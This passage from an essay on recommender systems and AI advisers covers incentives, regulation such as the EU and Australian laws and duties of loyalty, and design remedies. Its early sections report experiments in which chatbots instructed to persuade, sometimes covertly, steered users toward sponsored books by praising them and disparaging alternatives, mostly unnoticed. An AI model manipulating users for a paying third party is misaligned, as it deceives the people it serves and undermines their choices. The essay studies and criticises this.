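The researchers also tested a preference model, the software that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to score them. The top-scoring answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the answers overall. Raw user ratings would suggest a worse result, but ordinary training may still do little to reduce the problem. In the rated conversations, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though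 the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

### Advice that somebody has paid for

In the conversations with Claude, nobody had told the assistant to steer users towards a product. Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant is told to. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive it. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and others a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

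If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The last column of the table gives people's average score for spotting the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
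| Chatbot showed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference by itself. Telling the models to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, and only 22% of people in that group said they noticed any bias. The five models were about equally persuasive.

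The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and wrote about 67 more words on each. But people chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests why people miss the influence. They can discount a glowing recommendation, but may not notice that the other books were each described in one dull sentence.

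Disclosure through a warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the reported margins of error, the true effect could plausibly range from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half the participants choosing sponsored books. The two groups also took part in different studies a few weeks apart, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

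The experiment shows that chatbots can steer people, but not that this left them worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they weren't necessarily worse. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups weren't significant. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% more of the people in the three persuasion groups gave theirs up. A dealer who used the same methods to sell the commuter the wrong car would cost her $2,870. People might be more careful with a purchase that size than they were in this experiment, where nobody was spending their own money.

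Buyers may be able to counter an AI adviser's bias towards sponsored products by asking it for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models and found that adding this short request removed the bias in every model. The request doesn't help when the sponsored product is itself harmful. A table probably works because the model has to describe every product under the same headings, which makes it harder to leave out one product's faults or another's strengths.

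That study measured what models recommend, not what people buy. Asking for the table also helps only people who know to ask, and few people in the Compass trial refined their feeds unless the software prompted them. An adviser that produced the table without being asked would protect far more people.

### Features of a better adviser

The evidence favours an adviser that asks about a user's needs before it recommends anything. An adviser helping a commuter choose a car should first find out how far she drives and whether she tows anything, because the right choice depends on both. It should also show her every question it considers relevant, including those it didn't ask. A motoring association or consumer group could write the list of questions, which would make it harder for a dealer to leave out mileage.

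The adviser should then show the trade-offs in a table with the same rows for every car: price, yearly fuel cost, total cost over ten years and pulling power. The table should include an option or two she hadn't thought of. Sunstein imagines letting people choose between "Keep It Simple" and "Tell Me Everything" versions. The simple one could show three rows, as long as the ten-year cost is one of them.

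The adviser can calculate which car is cheapest to own, but it should leave the buyer to decide what the other features are worth. If she asks whether she is selfish to want the bigger car, it can help her think through her reasons without giving a verdict. The researchers who studied Claude suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users, as people do in close relationships. For everyday choices such as films, an adviser could also offer an occasional night without recommendations. For a decision like having a child, where Villiger argues that AI can't supply the missing values, it should leave those values blank.

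The adviser should also disclose who pays when the payment could affect its advice. "We earn $400 if you buy this car and nothing if you buy that one" gives the commuter more information than the word "Sponsored". No experiment described here has tested such a specific disclosure, and the results for labels are a reason not to rely on it. Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures: separating the system that recommends from the one that earns money, letting independent auditors inspect its instructions, and restricting the persuasive techniques it may use.

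An auditor could check for the seller's influence by giving the adviser the same buyer's details twice, once with the seller's instructions and once without. If the adviser recommends the efficient car to the commuter only when the instructions are missing, the seller has changed the advice. Companies rarely give auditors the access this test requires, and a company that earns commission has little reason to give it unless the law imposes a duty of loyalty to the user.

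## Why a provider would build such a system: revenue, competition and law

A car dealer loses a sale if its chatbot sends a commuter to a better car at a rival's showroom. A company that runs a feed has the same problem if the ranking users value earns less than the one that holds their attention. A workable design can therefore go unused unless a company gains by adopting it or loses by refusing.

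A company might instead want recommendation power, which Franck and Peitz (2026) define in *Recommendation Power* as a combination of two powers that researchers already recognised. Information power is control over which options people notice and compare. Intermediation power comes from standing between two sides of a market, especially when businesses depend on a platform to reach customers. A hotel-booking site that most travellers use has both, because a hotel it puts on page nine has few other ways to reach those travellers.

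Their benchmark is independent advice, which they compare with fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it systematically. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Objective | What a hotel-booking site might do |
|---|---|
| *Income now* | |
| Third-party transactions | Favour hotels that pay a higher commission |
| Own offers | Put its own holiday packages first |
| Extracting users' surplus | Show dearer rooms to people who seem willing to pay more |
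| Sponsored recommendation | Sell the top places |
| Advertising inventory | Lead people through extra pages that carry adverts |
| Preference learning | Show an unusual hotel to find out who clicks on it |
| *Income later* | |
| Engagement and retention | Send daily "deals" that bring people back |
| Perception shaping | List a very expensive hotel first so that the rest look cheap |
| Operational demand steering | Send guests to hotels with empty rooms |
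| Ecosystem dependence | Favour trips that need its car hire and payment services |
| Preserving the gateway | Push down hotels that encourage guests to book direct |
| *Influence, welfare and integrity* | |
| Third-party persuasion | Promote a region for a government that wants a better image |
| Ideological and social influence | Hide hotels whose owners' politics the founder dislikes |
| Welfare and public interest | Favour hotels that people can reach by train |
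| Platform integrity and safety | Demote hotels with fake reviews |

Some of these, such as demoting fake reviews, help the traveller. But even the welfare objective can depart from independent advice, since someone with an early flight may want the hotel by the airport. A recommender that empowers people fits the benchmark fairly well, but one that tries to change them for the better fits it only if they have asked for that.

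Outsiders can't easily tell which objective a ranking serves. A site might list its own packages first because they are cheap or because they earn it more, and users would see the same ranking either way. Franck and Peitz add that ranking involves a continuous series of design choices, so an authority investigating an abuse afterwards has no single act to examine.

### What each source of income rewards

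Suppose a video service can recommend a celebrity feud, a comedy sketch or a guitar lesson, and expects the viewer to watch them for 12, 8 and 5 minutes respectively. A service funded by advertising earns one cent per minute watched. One funded by commissions earns $20 whenever a shop sells a guitar through the lesson, which happens once in every 100 times the lesson is recommended. A subscription service charges $100 a year. For this service, the three videos raise the chance of renewal by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12 percentage points, and their makers are paid 2, 2 and 6 cents.

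| Funding | Feud | Comedy | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 12 cents | 8 cents | 5 cents |
| Commission | 0 cents | 0 cents | 20 cents |
| Subscription, after paying the makers | 3 cents | 8 cents | 6 cents |
| Public service | No direct income | No direct income | No direct income |

A provider funded by advertising has an incentive to recommend the feud, one funded by subscriptions the comedy, and one funded by commission the lesson. But commission depends on what the user buys, not on what the user learns, so the provider would earn even more by recommending a teacher who insists that beginners need a $900 guitar.

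Advertising is not always bad for users overall. In a theoretical model by Boorsma (2025), a platform gives people safe recommendations to raise its advertising revenue, although some of them would prefer to discover something new. It compensates them with lower fees, and consumers end up better off in total. The hip-hop fan might never hear jazz on such a service but would pay a lower fee.

Commission gives a seller or middleman a reason to recommend products that don't suit the buyer. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) identifies conditions under which a firm that knows its customers' tastes will sometimes recommend a purchase that reduces welfare. Banning such recommendations may help, but it could backfire if the firm, now recommending its product only to people who will like it, raises the price so far that some of them stop buying.

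A subscription service needs viewers to renew, not to watch for longer, although Netflix, which built its business on subscriptions, still starts the next episode automatically. Renewal is closer than viewing time to what viewers value, but people also renew because they have forgotten to cancel, and a subscriber who never watches costs the service nothing in royalties. The service also has an incentive to recommend works with lower royalties, as in the case of the listener steered towards cheap jazz.

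A public broadcaster earns nothing extra from any of the three videos, and its remit includes education, so it can pick the lesson. But it has to show that the public uses the service it pays for, so viewing figures can become a target again. Its managers also answer, directly or indirectly, to politicians.

### Whether a company loses users by asking for less of their time

In the long trials at YouTube and Facebook, ranking tabloid-style videos and clickbait lower did not reduce use in the end, which gives companies some reason for hope. Meta's survey-based change to Reels raised engagement immediately. But all of these changes were modest. They show that a company can remove some low-quality material without losing users, but they don't show that it could halve the time people spend and still prosper.

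Even a change that pays may take years to do so. Suppose one feed holds each user for 60 minutes a day and loses 2% of its users a month, while a calmer feed holds them for 50 minutes and loses 1%. If revenue follows minutes and no new users join:

Total after N months = minutes × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r), where r is the share of users who stay each month

The calmer feed's monthly revenue overtakes the other feed's after 18 months, but its total revenue takes about 42 months to catch up. A two-week test would show a loss of nearly 17%, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue would cancel the project.

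Competition can make the wait harder. If users who leave the calmer feed in the evening spend those ten minutes on a rival app, the rival gains advertising income and data about them. A law that makes rivals change too may help a willing company. Competition also gives dissatisfied users somewhere to go, but this is useful only if they can recognise a better feed and move to it without losing touch with their friends. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, argues that an off switch for personalisation is only a start, and favours encouraging open networks that separate the social network from the software that ranks its posts.

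### The main legal routes

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | At least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, and reasonable steps to reduce them | The same companies | In force |
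| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | No favouring of a company's own products in its rankings | Designated "gatekeepers" | In force |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | New consumer rules for unfair practices online, including addictive design | Businesses that deal with consumers | Proposal |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | A choice of default feed, and protection from foreseeable serious harm | Social media services for the feed; online services generally for the duty | Passed on 25 November; 12-month transition |
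| UK opt-in rule | Personalised feeds only for people who choose them | Social media platforms | Campaign |
| Duty of loyalty | No use of a person's data or trust against their interests | Online services or companies that run AI agents | Proposals |

Profiling means automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Article 38 lets users refuse profiling but doesn't require the alternative to serve any particular aim. A service could comply by showing everyone the most-watched videos, and the woman with the recipes might be shown car crashes again because they hold other people's attention too.

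An alternative feed, such as a newest-first tab, is a weak option if users have to select it again each time they open the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopen the app.

The systemic-risk articles can apply to the personalised feed itself. They cover risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, and Article 35 lists changes to recommenders among the possible remedies. The European Commission relied on these articles in its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, suggesting that TikTok switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. It also opened proceedings against Meta in 2024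 over possible addiction and "rabbit-hole" effects in children. Preliminary findings do not decide the outcome, but a final finding of breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Franck and Peitz conclude that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, constrains recommender design without regulating recommendation power as such. Its ban on self-preferencing would stop a gatekeeper's booking site from putting its own packages first, but would still let a feed rank by watch time.

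The proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover smaller companies that are not subject to the systemic-risk duties. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and they will need a definition that separates addictive features from enjoyable ones. They can draw on the Joint Research Centre's report on addictive design for that definition.

### Australia's choice of feed

The Australian law will require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, either with personalised recommendations or with posts from the friends and creators they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the vote gives the communications minister power to make the detailed rules. The department is consulting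 on those rules, and users' apps have not changed yet.

The September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lets the minister require "user empowerment tools", which let users manage how a service's design features work for them. It also requires providers to assess the risks of their services in writing at least once a year and before any change that could add new risks. They must name the design features that create each risk, and record how well they expect their remedies to work and why. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the law as passed requires yearly written assessments.

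For adults, though, the draft's idea of safety covers seriously harmful material, such as incitement to violence or suicide. It includes harm from design features only for children. An adult who loses her evenings to harmless videos that are hard to stop watching would get the choice of feed and little else.

The draft also defines recommenders very broadly. A service has a "recommender feature" if it can use any information it has associated with a user's account to select and display material. Taken literally, that includes a newest-first list of posts from followed accounts, since producing it requires the user's follow list. The draft treats every recommender feature as having "negative behavioural impacts" and requires social media services to prevent these features from operating for children under 16, whether a feed teaches them guitar or shows them car crashes.

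Penalties affect whether a company takes these rules seriously. The government first proposed a maximum of A$109.2 million, about 0.05% of annual turnover for a company that turns over A$200 billion a year. Amendments by the Greens, a minor party whose votes the government needed in the Senate, raised the maximum to 5% of worldwide turnover where that is higher, which would be A$10 billion for the same company. A court would decide the actual amount.

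The law may not last long enough for companies to build systems that comply with it. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

Teach Us Consent, the group whose campaign preceded the Australian law, now wants Britain to follow. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) lists former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand among the campaign's supporters. The British government replied that it was bringing in a ban on social media for under-16s, which does not address the campaign's demand about adults' feeds.

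An Irish bill goes further than the Australian law. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a ban on video-sharing platforms using any recommender algorithm for users under 18 or of unknown age. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in after seeing alternatives. An Irish adult who did nothing would therefore not get a personalised feed, whereas an Australian who dismisses the notification might keep theirs, depending on how the minister writes the rules.

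### Duties of loyalty

Letting users choose their feed does little to help someone who asks an AI agent to buy a car. Proposals for a duty of loyalty borrow from the law on human agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, agents must act loyally for the benefit of the person they represent and may not take a material benefit from the other side of a deal without that person's consent. A person hired to buy a car who secretly accepted $400 from the dealer could be sued for breaching this duty.

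The *Restatement* does not treat software as an agent in this sense, so a new law would have to place the duty on the company that runs it. One example is the US Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 and that has not become law. It would forbid online services from using a person's data to benefit themselves at that person's expense, if doing so would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The commuter who overpays by $2,870 could probably show financial harm, but the viewer who lost an evening to celebrity feuds probably couldn't.

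The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business funded by behavioural advertising profits from conduct a loyal agent would avoid. This is a strong objection to adding a duty of loyalty to a feed that is still funded by advertising. It is weaker for an agent that charges its user a fee, since that agent can refuse commissions and stay in business.

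A loyalty requirement also has to define whether the agent should serve the user's wishes or his interests. An agent that buys whatever its user asks for at midnight is serving his impulses, but if it refuses, it may be serving only its designer's idea of his interests. A duty not to take secret payments does not require settling this question, so it is the easiest part of the proposal to defend and enforce.

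### A right to constructive optimization

Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, criticise the Digital Services Act's approach and propose a more ambitious standard. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The largest platforms perform a public function.
2. People therefore have a claim on them as democratic citizens as well as consumers.
3. That claim includes having the platforms respect people's interests when they decide what to optimise.
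4. Recommenders should promote self-determination and self-development, two values that the philosopher Iris Marion Young placed at the centre of justice.
5. They should do so in a way that is inclusive, politically equal, reasonable and public.

For Young, self-development means being able to learn and use satisfying skills, and self-determination means taking part in decisions about one's own actions and their conditions. These are close to transformation and empowerment, respectively. Most users will stay with a personalised feed, and this right would apply to the feed's purpose, which the option to leave it does not. A job site that never shows the warehouse worker an apprenticeship might comply with Article 38 and still fail to support his self-development.

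The right is a proposal, also offered as a way to interpret existing law. The right alone would be hard for a court to apply, because judges can check whether a button works but would struggle to decide how many apprenticeships or how much jazz a system must recommend to support a user's self-development.

### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, propose leaving more of that decision to the people a recommender affects. Designers currently think of an improvement, test it on old data, sometimes show it to a few users, and then run an A/B test. Users mostly take part by evaluating someone else's idea, often without knowing it.

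Users can participate much more than this. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a spectrum that starts with consultation, in which designers informally ask people's opinions. Involvement gives people substantive chances to contribute to decisions, participation lets them guide the process and even set its agenda, and co-production gives them an equal say over goals and outcomes. They also draw on a distinction between "power to" and "power over". Instagram's topic list gives a user power to adjust her own feed, while co-design would give users a share of the power over how the company builds and judges the feed.

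On a music service, for example, listeners want to hear about new releases, artists may want the service to promote recent songs instead of old hits, and the operator has to make a profit. Under full co-production, all of them would first decide whether they need a recommender. They would then choose the data it may use, the ranking criteria and the measures of success. They would have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the test results justify a launch. A company is least likely to give up this last power, because being outvoted could reduce its revenue.

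The approach also faces practical obstacles. Even experienced designers find evaluation metrics hard to interpret, and nobody can see unfairness towards artists from one listener's playlist. Participants may want incompatible things, and no workshop can represent a service's users worldwide. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore expect the approach to start with small systems, such as one commissioned by an artists' collective to help buyers find its members' work. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to develop many of the methods. Critics of "participatory AI" also complain that some projects hold one workshop to collect comments on a finished idea, and a company could then advertise those comments as its users' consent.

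### Who would switch, and who sets the standard

An opt-out may change very little. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only about 20% said they would turn off personalised recommendations if given the option. Even fewer might actually do so, because people rarely use controls they have to look for. People can also be alarmed by recommenders and still want to keep their own. In the British campaign's poll of 1,966 adults, 90% were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health.

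The people who do switch may not get what they hoped for. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite research in which some personalisation left everyone involved better off than a best-seller list did. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian science news service, objects that an all-or-nothing choice doesn't suit people who want a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow. GeekRadar notes that the Australian choice determines whose posts appear but not their order. A platform could rank friends' posts by predicted engagement, put the angriest first, and still call the result a following feed. It has a commercial reason to make that feed dull, since users who give up on it return to the feed that earns more. The rules would have to cover ordering as well, or let outside developers supply the alternative feed.

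Critics also object that stronger rules threaten free speech. Taylor called the Australian bill a "blank check for political censorship", and the US ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. This worry has some basis, because the September draft lets a minister add to the list of seriously harmful material. The objection applies much less to the duty to offer a feed of followed accounts, since the user decides whom to follow.

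A duty to reduce risks to democracy would address some of the political effects that researchers have found on X, but someone would have to decide which effects are bad. UTS (2026), an Australian university, criticised the draft for defining safety so narrowly that it would probably leave out risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights, which the European law covers. But the narrow definition also gives officials fewer grounds for intervening in political speech.

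Governments can influence recommenders without defining what makes a recommendation good. They can require platforms to keep the settings users choose and to publish how users rate their time under each ranking offered. They can also require advisers to refuse secret payments, and give independent researchers access to test whether the controls work. Under such rules, a company could still keep a feed that most of its users regret using, but it would have to publish their ratings.
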